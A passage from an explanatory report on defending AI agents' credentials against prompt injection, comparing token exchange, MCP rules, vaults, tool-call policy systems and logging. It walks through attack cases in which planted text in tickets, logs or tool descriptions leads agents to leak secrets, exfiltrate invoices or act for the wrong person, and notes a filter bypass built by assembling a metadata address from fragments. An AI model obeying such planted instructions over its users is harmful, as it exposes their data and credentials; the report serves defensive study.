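A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but automated attackers don't need much time. The attackers in the Cloudflare case requested about 400 database copies within an hour, and at that pace a 15-minute token would still allow about 100. A short lifetime also gives little protection while the attacker controls the agent, because the agent can fetch a new token whenever the old one expires.

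Replacing permanent keys, such as the one stolen in the poisoned job interview, brings the greatest benefit. AWS lets programs in its cloud exchange their AWS credentials for short-lived tokens that outside services accept, so nobody has to store permanent keys for those services (AWS, 2026). Administrators can use a permission policy to control how long the tokens last and which services they are intended for. AWS extended this feature to its European Sovereign Cloud in August 2026.

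### One audience, and MCP's ban on passing tokens through

If a company's agent connects to a stranger's MCP server and presents a token that the company's cloud also accepts, the stranger could use the token there. MCP requires protected servers to check a token's audience, which is meant to prevent this. It also forbids servers from passing a client's token through to another service. This ban also keeps records accurate, because a service that received the client's token could not tell that the server had made the call.

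An audience limit therefore blocks credential relay from one service to another, but a thief can still use the token at its intended service. The rules also don't limit the server's own credentials, so an MCP server could follow both rules and still call the cloud with one broad managed identity for every user.

Some of AWS's own examples forward tokens. AWS's *AgentCore Gateway User Federation* describes a sample that passes the user's token through the agent platform, a gateway and the final interface, each of which validates it. These checks confirm that the token is genuine, but any component that receives it could use it at the others. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, which reproduces an AWS guide, says forwarding can be sufficient when an agent serves a single customer organisation and the token's audience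 already matches the service behind it. Forwarding is reasonable where one company controls every component, but an MCP server that forwarded the token would break the ban.

### The MCP revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, an MCP client opened a session with a particular server. The new version of MCP removed sessions, so each request now carries the client's details and any copy of the server can answer it. To continue earlier work, the client passes back a handle, a string that identifies saved information such as the state of a long task.

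*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the new MCP specification moves security duties from the protocol to developers who implement it. Handles appear in the conversation with the model, so planted text might get an agent to reveal one or use one the attacker supplies. Kale, who builds agent systems, treats a handle obtained this way as a valid credential.

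That is true only if the server accepts a handle from anyone. If the server ties each handle to the user who created it, an attacker can't use a stolen one without that user's token. Planted text could still get the user's own agent to misuse the handle.

Kale's broader criticism is more convincing. Developers must now tie handles and long-running tasks to the right user themselves, and the study of caller identity confusion found many servers that already failed to do this for stored logins. The revision also has security advantages. It brings MCP closer to standard OAuth, and a server that checks every request has more chances to stop an attack than one that checks only at the start of a session.

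### A request through a token exchange

A server that can't forward a user's token can still act for that user by using token exchange to get a new token that carries the user's identity but has a different audience and fewer permissions.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in August 2026, describes an exchange for an agent that a company's sales and finance staff share. A salesperson might ask the agent for current sales opportunities, which the company keeps in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records.

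1. The salesperson signs in through Amazon Cognito, AWS's login service. Cognito issues a signed access token that contains the user's identifier, the department, the issuer and an expiry time.
2. The chat application sends the question and this token to AgentCore. AgentCore checks the signature, issuer, expiry time and department before it starts the agent's code.
3. AgentCore exchanges the access token for a workload access token, which binds the user's identity to the agent's. This token works only at AgentCore's own services.
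4. The agent presents the workload access token to AgentCore's credential service and asks for a Salesforce token. It can't choose a different user, because the workload token already fixes who the user is.
5. The credential service fetches the application's Salesforce secret from a vault and sends Salesforce the user's identity. The agent never receives the secret.
6. Salesforce matches the identifier to a user account and issues an access token limited to that user's rights. The credential service passes the token to the agent.
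7. The agent calls Salesforce with the token, and Salesforce returns only records that the salesperson may see.

If a customer record contains planted instructions to fetch the finance department's invoices, Salesforce will return only those the salesperson can open. A server that uses one broad identity for all users would return the others too.

Token exchange limits the agent to the user's rights, which may be much wider than the user's request. AWS's sample code doesn't request specific Salesforce scopes, so unless the company otherwise restricts the application, an agent that only needs to list opportunities may also be able to change them. Token exchange would not have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, because the reviewer had permission for everything the agent did. The agent's code also receives the Salesforce token, so an injected agent might be able to leak it.

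AWS uses a variation for its database service, DynamoDB. The agent sends AWS's token service an identity token from Cognito, which names the user's department and the application the token was issued for. It gets back credentials that carry the department as a label and last 900 seconds. A permission rule compares the label with the department that owns the requested records. The agent's own role can't read the table, so an injected agent can't get the records by skipping the exchange.

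In AWS's example, the token service accepts the identity token from anyone who presents it, so a thief who takes that token can get around the 15-minute limit by requesting new credentials until the token expires. Those credentials work only for that department's records.

Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* quotes AWS's claim that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". The claim fairly describes the database rule, but it may not hold for the design's third data source, a searchable document collection, where the agent's own code adds the department filter. An agent that can run code might search without the filter, though one that only supplies search words can't remove it. AWS acknowledges that this control is weaker and suggests separate collections for stricter isolation.

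### Identities for the agents themselves

A token exchange on behalf of a user requires a signed-in user. An agent triggered by a stranger's ticket has no user token to exchange, so it needs its own permissions.

In December 2026, AWS presented IAM for Agents, which ITPro says will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes what is probably the same service. The platform running an agent confirms which program it is running (attestation), and AWS assigns an identity on that basis. Administrators can then distinguish between agents that share a role in both access policies and AWS's activity log. The preview covers AgentCore and AWS's Kubernetes service.

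Microsoft announced a counterpart, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025. It registers agents in the same company directory as employees and ordinary programs. An administrator can give an agent its own permissions, or disable the agent without locking out the person who uses it.

An injected agent would normally pass attestation, because planted text doesn't change which program is running. The benefit of the new identities comes from the permissions attached to them. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* presents them as an alternative to letting agents work with an employee's permissions. In the Azure DevOps attack, an agent whose own identity only allowed it to review code could not have started a pipeline, even though the reviewer could.

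An agent identity that serves many employees can recreate the problem that token exchange solves, because the agent may have rights that a particular user lacks. The safest arrangement would permit an action only if both the agent and the user are authorized to perform it.

### Records of who delegated what

When one agent gives another a task, the receiver also needs to know where the request came from. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a token grows as the task moves between agents. The person or system that starts the task signs an initial block with the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block that names the receiver and the purpose. The agent can narrow the permissions but can't widen them. The last agent can also add a record of the result.

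In the earlier example of the text message that asked for Slack's removal, the settings agent would have refused the request if the first agent had been allowed only to read messages. But if the first agent had broad permissions, planted text could get it to pass them all on.

The OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, defines an optional field that identifies who is acting for the user and can also list earlier actors. A token can therefore record that a settings agent is acting for a user after receiving the task from a messaging agent. Prakash's claim that an exchange produces "a new token with no record of the original authorization chain" is too strong. Prakash's own survey mentions two proposed OAuth extensions that carry similar information.

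The claim is closer to the truth in practice, because developers can leave the record out. AWS's Salesforce configuration sets the actor token to "None", so the exchange identifies the user to Salesforce but doesn't separately identify the agent. The standard also treats earlier actors as information only, so a service shouldn't base access decisions on them.

Prakash is also right that an OAuth token's holder normally has to ask the issuing server for a narrower token, whereas an agent using AIP can narrow a token itself. That would help when agents belong to companies that share no login server. Within one company, token exchange may be enough. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes a Keycard product that exchanges the token at every handoff and links each token to the original user and request, although this is the vendor's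 description and not a test result.

AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests. The attacks fell into six categories, and the number of categories is more informative than the number of attempts because a signature check gives the same result each time. In a test with several agents, AIP added only 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Prakash also compares AIP with ten alternatives on seven properties. AIP has all seven and none of the others has more than four, but Prakash chose the properties.

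Even a perfect delegation record doesn't show whether a stranger's text prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues argue that a permission decision needs to account for both how authority reached the agent and how content reached it. AIP's delegation blocks record only how authority reached it.

### Binding a credential to a key or a network

A service can make a copied token useless by requiring the caller to prove possession of a private key. The issuer links the token to the key, and the caller uses the key to sign each request. If the key is stored in a hardware chip that can sign with it but can't export it, an injected agent can send an attacker the token but not the key. *Agent Authenticator* proposes hardware-bound credentials based on this idea.

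AWS's request signing is only partly similar. Zuplo's *AWS IAM (SigV4) authentication for MCP servers* describes an agent that signs every request to an MCP server with its role's temporary keys. The signature covers a hash of the message, so someone who intercepts a request can't reuse the signature for a different one. But the signing keys are in the agent's environment, and an attacker who obtains them can sign requests elsewhere. MCP clients don't support this signing themselves, so AWS provides a program that runs alongside the client and signs requests for it.

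A service can also refuse calls from outside an approved network. At Hugging Face, this kind of check made some of the stolen database credentials useless. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* explains how owners can now use resource policies, which AgentCore lacked when Sonrai tested it, to control who calls an agent and require traffic to stay on a private network. To stop credentials stolen from the agent from working elsewhere, the owner also has to restrict the agent's role or the services it calls.

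Neither kind of binding stops misuse of a credential on the agent's own machine, and an attacker who can run code there can also send a series of calls through that machine.

### Brokers that keep secrets away from the model

A broker stores a secret and supplies access when an agent needs it, but some brokers still give the agent a usable credential. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* describes IAM Credential Broker, which AWS released in preview in November 2026. For services that use OAuth, the broker keeps the original credentials and gives the program only short-lived tokens. For services that use API keys, it apparently gives the program the key itself. After a user's first approval, the broker renews tokens in the background so that the agent can finish its task without asking again, which would also help an injected agent keep its access.

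1Password's tool for OpenAI's Codex adds secrets to a running program after the user approves, so Codex sees only placeholders in the code. According to Biometric Update, the tool doesn't write the secrets to disk. However, Codex may have written the program that receives them, so an attacker could plant text to try to get Codex to add a line that prints the secrets or sends them out.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a stricter design, in which neither the model nor the code it runs receives the secret. The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's product. They describe how a secret can cause harm in five stages:

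1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: the system copies it into conversation history, logs, memory, generated code or error messages.
3. Trigger: planted text, a malicious tool reply or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. Execution: a token with broad permissions allows the agent or attacker to read data, delete it or reach other systems.
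5. Persistence: a long-lived token continues to work outside the original agent and session.

Corvic's vault is meant to eliminate the first two stages. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and sends a request without a credential. A trusted component outside the code's sandbox adds the credential if the request goes to the address configured for that connector.

The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics. They evaluated 16 probes and set the expected result of each in advance. GitHub returned the details of a logged-in user even though the code had supplied no credential. This control mattered because a sandbox without a working network connection would have passed most of the other tests.

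The researchers searched 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files and found no secrets. To test for leaks to other sites, they called three echo services, which send back the request they receive. None of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's interface rejected the code's requests because they lacked a login, even while the GitHub connector was attached. Requests to the AWS and Google metadata services timed out after six seconds.

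All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a request header and FRED requires it in the web address. The request failed without exposing the key.

These results are good evidence that the vault worked as intended in this configuration. They are weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who looks for unusual paths. The AWS metadata test used only the first version of the service, and the researchers note that a timeout doesn't prove isolation. They didn't test redirects, which were the weakness in Google's MCP Toolbox, or an approved site that an attacker had taken over. The probes also didn't measure how often a model using the vault would follow planted text. The researchers say an established injection benchmark would be the most valuable next step.

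The estimates of how much the vault reduces eight threats come from multiplying each threat's likelihood by its impact, both scored from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
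| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are the researchers' own judgments on an ordinal scale, so they are more useful for ranking risks than for measuring how much more dangerous one is than another. The over-privileged connector has the highest remaining score, and its drop from 20 to 15 is a single step down in either likelihood or impact.

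The score stays high because the vault checks where a request is going but doesn't limit what the credential can do there. Suppose a company's GitHub connector can write to all its repositories. If planted text gets the agent to delete one, the vault still adds the credential, because the request goes to GitHub. The agent could also copy private code into a public comment on GitHub, where the attacker can read it. A read-only credential would block both actions, but an agent that posts code reviews needs write access.

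## Defences at the model, at the tool call and in the logs

A credential that lets an agent write to a repository allows both the change its owner wanted and one that an attacker planted. To tell them apart, defenders have to judge what the agent is doing. They can try to do this at the model, in the code that runs tool calls, or afterwards in the logs.

### Training, classifiers and spotlighting

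Developers train models to resist injection using examples in which a document or tool result contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a benchmark of 27 models that measured how often each attempted an unauthorised action after reading planted text. The average was 18.9% for 15 flagship models and 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones, which companies may prefer for agents that handle a lot of traffic. Training is probably one reason for the gap, though flagship models are also generally more capable.

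Related tests show that a model can resist one wording of a planted instruction and obey another. Google's Gemma 3 12B never obeyed a crude version, but it obeyed 57.1% of the time when the same request looked like a necessary step of the user's task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. One person wrote all the test texts, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, training only makes some outputs less likely, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

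In the LogJack tests, input classifiers, such as the cloud providers' guardrails, missed nearly every attack hidden in a log. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* cites earlier research showing that attackers can automatically adjust a text until a detector accepts it, and that planted text can also give instructions to a detector that is a language model.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless texts. In a million texts, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 harmless texts, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the harness withheld every flagged text, the agent could lose harmless text it needed to do its job, such as an error message.

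Spotlighting means marking untrusted text, which Microsoft's Azure DevOps server did not do for pull requests. The harness can put the text between special boundaries, insert a marker between its words or encode it. The developer then tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. This adds little overhead, but the model still has to interpret the mark correctly each time. If the agent's job is to find and apply repair steps, marking a log as untrusted also doesn't determine whether the agent should follow a repair step in it.

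Using all three defences together helps, but perhaps less than one would expect from their separate failure rates. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and a model follows 5% of planted instructions, 0.5% of attacks should succeed, provided the two failures are independent. They probably aren't, because a planted instruction that resembles routine maintenance is more likely to get past both.

In August 2026, The Hacker News reported the CoreBreak flaws, in which some harnesses accepted tool calls that no model had made. Checks placed only at the model did not apply to those calls.

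### Rules for each tool call

Code between the model and its tools can check every proposed call against a set of rules and block any call they forbid, however persuasive the planted text was. Whether this protects a company depends on which calls the rules forbid.

Mellafe Zuvic objects that many frameworks check only which tools an agent has. He calls this capability gating and contrasts it with per-call authorization, which decides whether to allow a particular call with particular values. He read the source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them limited the available tools, but none checked the values against a mandatory policy by default. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check.

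Mellafe Zuvic's own system, ScopeGate, permits a call only if the operator has listed the tool, the restricted values are on an approved list, and any payment is below a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that stops them from being repeated. In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate blocked the same call.

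ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared attempts to evade its rules and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was told why each call was refused and could try again. These tests revealed a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted a "not a number" value as a payment amount. ScopeGate refused none of the harmless calls in the main control, but there were only ten, so this is weak evidence of how rarely it would refuse legitimate calls in a busy company.

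### A secret with a label

A list of approved values can't express that an agent may send email in general, but not after it has read a password. Information-flow control can, because it tracks where data came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, from January 2026, does this in a system called SEAgent. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which the agent can't change the rules that bind it. Applied to the ticket agent from earlier examples, it would work like this:

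1. An administrator labels the tools. The vault tool returns private, highly sensitive data, and the ticket tool returns unverified text from outside the company.
2. An employee asks the agent to answer a ticket. SEAgent starts a graph with an arrow from the employee to the agent.
3. The agent reads the ticket, which contains planted instructions. SEAgent adds an arrow from the ticket tool to the agent.
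4. The agent follows the instructions and reads a password from the vault. SEAgent adds an arrow from the vault tool to the agent, so the graph now records that the agent has received private data.
5. The agent tries to email the password to the attacker. SEAgent finds a path from the vault tool through the agent to the email tool, and a rule forbids that path. It blocks the call before the email leaves.

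SEAgent doesn't search the email for the password, so the agent can't get around the rule by encoding or splitting the password. But the rule would also block a harmless email written after step 4, because SEAgent can't determine which parts of the model's output depend on the password. To limit these false alarms, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context after each user request. A separate memory component restores earlier material, with the record of its origin, when a later request needs it.

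The published rule names only the email tool, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule covers. An administrator would therefore need further rules for other ways to send data out, such as a public reply to the ticket.

Another rule blocks consequential actions after the agent has read unverified text from outside. In the checkout example, the agent can't restart the service after reading the logs if the administrator has labelled them as unverified. Labelling them as trusted would mean that a stranger's planted text could cause the restart. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking the call, but the user then has to decide whether to allow it.

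### Results for SEAgent, Progent and Omega

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an unprotected agent and in none with SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, SEAgent reduced the success rate of every type of attack to zero, including one that had succeeded in 80% of cases. A language model proposed the tool labels and people corrected them, so these results assume accurate labels.

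The researchers measured SEAgent's effect on ordinary work with a different benchmark, API-Bank. The share of correct tool calls rose by about four percentage points in tasks with one tool or at least three, and fell by eight in tasks with two. SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. In a second version of the test with the memory component switched on, correctness averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent, and one-tool tasks took about three times as long. Because the security and usefulness results come from different tasks, they don't show how much useful work an agent could do under the rules that stopped every attack.

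*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite by default, blocking any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have planted. If an engineer asks to give a service read access to one storage container, the rules can permit only that call. A planted instruction to grant write access would then fail, even though the two calls look much alike.

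Some tasks need permissions that nobody can predict at the start, so the language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

A policy change needs approval if it would allow any call that the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that proves statements about logical rules, checks this. Planted text may therefore fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen the agent's permissions without approval.

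Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first set of rules alone brought it down to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

In the main tests, however, Progent automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved changes therefore contributed little to these results, which depended mostly on GPT-4o writing sensible rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text in a tool result may lead it to relax its restrictions. The solver protects against this only if whoever approves changes refuses the bad ones.

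Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, combine tool-call rules with hardware protection. Their system, Omega, runs agents in encrypted virtual machines that even the cloud operator can't read, and checks their calls outside the agents' environment. Its rules can limit tools, servers, values and the number of calls. A limit on the number of calls could stop the support agent from reading every customer record one at a time, which a narrow role can't prevent.

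Bodea and colleagues adapted the MCPSecBench benchmark and tested five types of attack. Between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded without Omega's rules, and none succeeded with them. For one type, an altered bank transfer, the zero holds only if the user refuses to confirm the wrong amount. The researchers also wrote a suitable rule for each attack. The result is good evidence that Omega enforces its rules, but not that an administrator would have written the right ones in advance.

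With OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without planted text and 71.2% of requests with it. Omega's rules raised the 71.2% to 81%, because the agent sometimes corrected its plan after a refusal. Blocking an attack still didn't always let the agent complete the user's task. The prototype also lacked one of the planned layers of isolation between agents.

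| System | Attack success, before and after | Ordinary work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 39.1% to 0% on AgentDojo | From 8 points lower to 4 points higher on API-Bank, by number of tools | A few milliseconds for rule checks, more with the memory component |
| Progent | 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo | About unchanged, according to Shi and colleagues | Approval for 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo |
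| Omega | 90–100% to 0% on an adapted MCPSecBench | 81% correct under attack, compared with 99% without one | About 40 milliseconds per check |

The tests used different attacks and models, so the table doesn't rank the systems.

### Whose request does a call serve?

An agent's permission to use a tool doesn't establish whose request it is carrying out. Mellafe Zuvic includes the requester in his definition of per-call authorization, but ScopeGate's published algorithm doesn't check who made the request. Suppose a company's list of approved refund accounts includes every customer's account. An attacker who is also a customer could plant a request for a refund to their own account, and the list wouldn't stop it.

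*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes the underlying problem: a program becomes a confused deputy when it uses a permission that it holds itself but that didn't come with the original request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes to prevent this by giving an agent only the permissions shared by everyone in the delegation chain. An engineer allowed to read only one service's logs then couldn't use the agent to read another's.

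This check handles an engineer who asks for too much, but not a stranger who plants an instruction in the logs. The stranger never delegated anything, so the check doesn't account for the stranger's lack of permission. If both the engineer and the agent may restart the service, a planted instruction to restart it passes. Surapani and colleagues want permission decisions to consider content as well as authority, so they track the two in separate graphs. A mailbox belongs in both graphs, because an agent needs permission to read it and may find an attacker's text inside.

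The other designs answer different parts of the question:

- SEAgent records which tools and agents influenced a call. It can recognise that a stranger's text came before the restart, but its labels don't describe what any particular person may do.
- Progent ties calls to the user's task. It assumes that the user is honest, and doesn't itself establish what the user has permission to do.
- Omega lets the user submit a policy with each request. It enforces that policy, but its rules don't track whether a permitted call originated in planted text.

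A test in the SEAgent paper shows why prompt injection is hard to prevent completely. The researchers attacked CaMeL, a system that plans its tool calls before reading untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to let her daughter into the house, using the identification number in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different number, so the agent carried out its original plan for the wrong person. SEAgent's rule against consequential actions after reading unverified text could block this call, but it would also block the same call when the number was genuine. The system needs a trusted source for the daughter's number, such as the homeowner or a verified directory.

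### Human approval

A person can sometimes supply the missing judgement. Microsoft recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as access to financial data or changes to accounts. Approval works only if the request contains enough information. In Omega's bank transfer attack, planted text adds 1,000 to a payment of 125 dollars. Users can notice the change if they read the amount, but they have no reason to refuse if they are asked only whether to allow a transfer.

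Approval takes time, and people who get too many requests start to click without reading. At the 6% rate from Progent's AgentDojo tests, an agent whose rules changed 500 times a day would produce 30 requests. SEAgent lets users always allow the same pattern, which reduces interruptions, but one careless click then creates a permanent exception. An agent that works through tickets at night must either wait for someone or run without approval.

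Companies can reserve human review for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as widening a role's permissions. An attacker could still do a lot of harm through actions too common for anyone to review.

### Limits on outbound connections

A company can also let its agents connect only to approved servers, which blocks any attempt to send a token straight to an attacker's website. But this gives no protection if the attacker controls an approved server or can read what an agent posts there, as the contributor could in the Azure DevOps attack.

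In an illustrative example from Microsoft, a finance team's agent uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. Someone edits the description of the server's tool to include hidden instructions. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent summarises the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes the summary in its request to the server. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker. The team had approved the server, and the analyst had permission to read the data.

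Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions, and using data-loss prevention software to check what tool calls send out. This software can find recognisable data such as card numbers, but it may miss sensitive information summarised in ordinary prose. Microsoft gives no detection rates for these measures.

The main drawback of an outbound limit is that it makes the agent less useful. A coding agent that can't reach a new package site can't install from it, and a research agent may be little use without the open web. Someone also has to maintain the list of approved destinations. The limit works best for an agent with a few fixed destinations, and it doesn't prevent misuse through an approved service, such as deleting a database.

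### What AgentCore records by default

If none of these controls stops an attack, the company has to find it in the logs, but logs can omit a lot, as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's do. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* examined what AgentCore records by default during attacks in which a caller runs commands, code or a browser in the same environment as the agent's credentials.

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records by default that someone created an AgentCore resource and assigned it a role. It records the later calls that an attacker would use to take the role's credentials only if the customer turns on data events, an optional and more detailed type of record. Even then, CloudTrail records who called, when, from which network address and on which resource, but not the submitted command or code. Another log may include the command or code, depending on the part of AgentCore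 involved.

| Part of AgentCore | Is there a record of what the caller submitted? |
|---|---|
| Runtime and Harness | Yes, commands appear in a log that AWS creates automatically |
| Code Interpreter | Only if the customer sets up log delivery |
| Browser | No, AWS records only details of the session |

More logging can also expose credentials. Once a customer turns on log delivery for the Code Interpreter, the log contains the program's output as well as its code. In BeyondTrust's test, that output included the stolen credentials. Anyone who could read the log before those credentials expired could have used them, so the customer has to protect the log as carefully as stored credentials.

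The automatic log for the Runtime and Harness also records only commands that a caller submits directly. If planted text causes the agent to query the metadata service with its own web tool, the log would not record the query. To capture it, the company would need the harness to log its tool calls, preferably with the text the model read before each one.

### Signals that remain

Misuse is hard to detect because a prompt-injected agent often takes the same actions it takes every day. In Microsoft's example, each action was within the agent's normal limits, and the default settings might raise no alert. For detecting credential theft, more useful signals are a request that mentions the metadata service and use of the agent's role from an unexpected place.

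Ordinary programs also get credentials from the metadata service, but a person or model rarely needs to write out its address. BeyondTrust suggests alerting on submitted commands that contain the address or part of the credential path. A simple text search could miss a command that assembles the address from fragments, a method that already bypassed AWS's filter in the Code Interpreter.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime Prompt Targeting Credentials or Instance Metadata* is a detection rule that searches prompts instead of commands. Every ten minutes it looks for metadata addresses, names of AWS keys, and typical jailbreak phrases combined with requests for secrets. It raises an alert even if the model refused, which can warn a company about an attacker who is still experimenting. The customer must first turn on and collect the AgentCore logs.

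The rule checks only the caller's prompt, so it is better suited to direct than to indirect prompt injection. It could have caught the chat message in Zenity's attack, but if an employee asks for a summary of a document that contains a planted instruction, the prompt itself is harmless. A company could apply a similar search to tool results, but it would probably find more harmless matches there, since technical documents often mention the metadata service.

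Elastic also advises investigators to look for use of the agent's role outside AgentCore, a signal that doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the injected text. If calls under the role normally come from one private network and suddenly come from a home computer, someone has probably copied its credentials. The signal doesn't appear if the attacker sends the calls through the agent's own machine or gets the agent to misuse its access itself. For those cases, Microsoft suggests alerts for new destinations, larger requests and unusual queries, though an agent whose work changes every day has no stable pattern to compare them with.

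### Who caused the last action?

Even after finding a harmful action, an investigator may struggle to establish who caused it. In the earlier access chain from the ticket agent to storage, each system would record a different part of the attack:

1. The ticket system records the outsider's message.
2. The vault's log names the ticket agent's role, which read the secret.
3. The build pipeline's log shows that someone used a valid secret to start it.
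4. The storage log names the pipeline's role, which copied the files.

The storage log alone points to the pipeline, and none of the four records shows that the ticket caused the copy. AgentCore gives each session an identifier, and Elastic recommends using it to find other prompts from the same conversation. A stolen secret doesn't carry the identifier, so the link can disappear when the attacker uses the secret outside the session. The investigator then has to compare times and network addresses, but a busy pipeline may have started dozens of jobs in the same minute.

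Omega keeps a more complete record by linking an agent's actions to their inputs and the policy in force. Its log is tamper-evident, meaning that any change to an entry leaves signs. But the log covers only actions that pass through Omega, and it can't prove which input the model acted on. If an agent reads twenty log entries and a user's question before it changes a setting, Omega's record, if accurate, lists all twenty-one texts and the change. A planted instruction that matches the action exactly is strong evidence of an attack. If the instruction resembles an ordinary repair step, the record could reflect either an attack or a mistake by the model.
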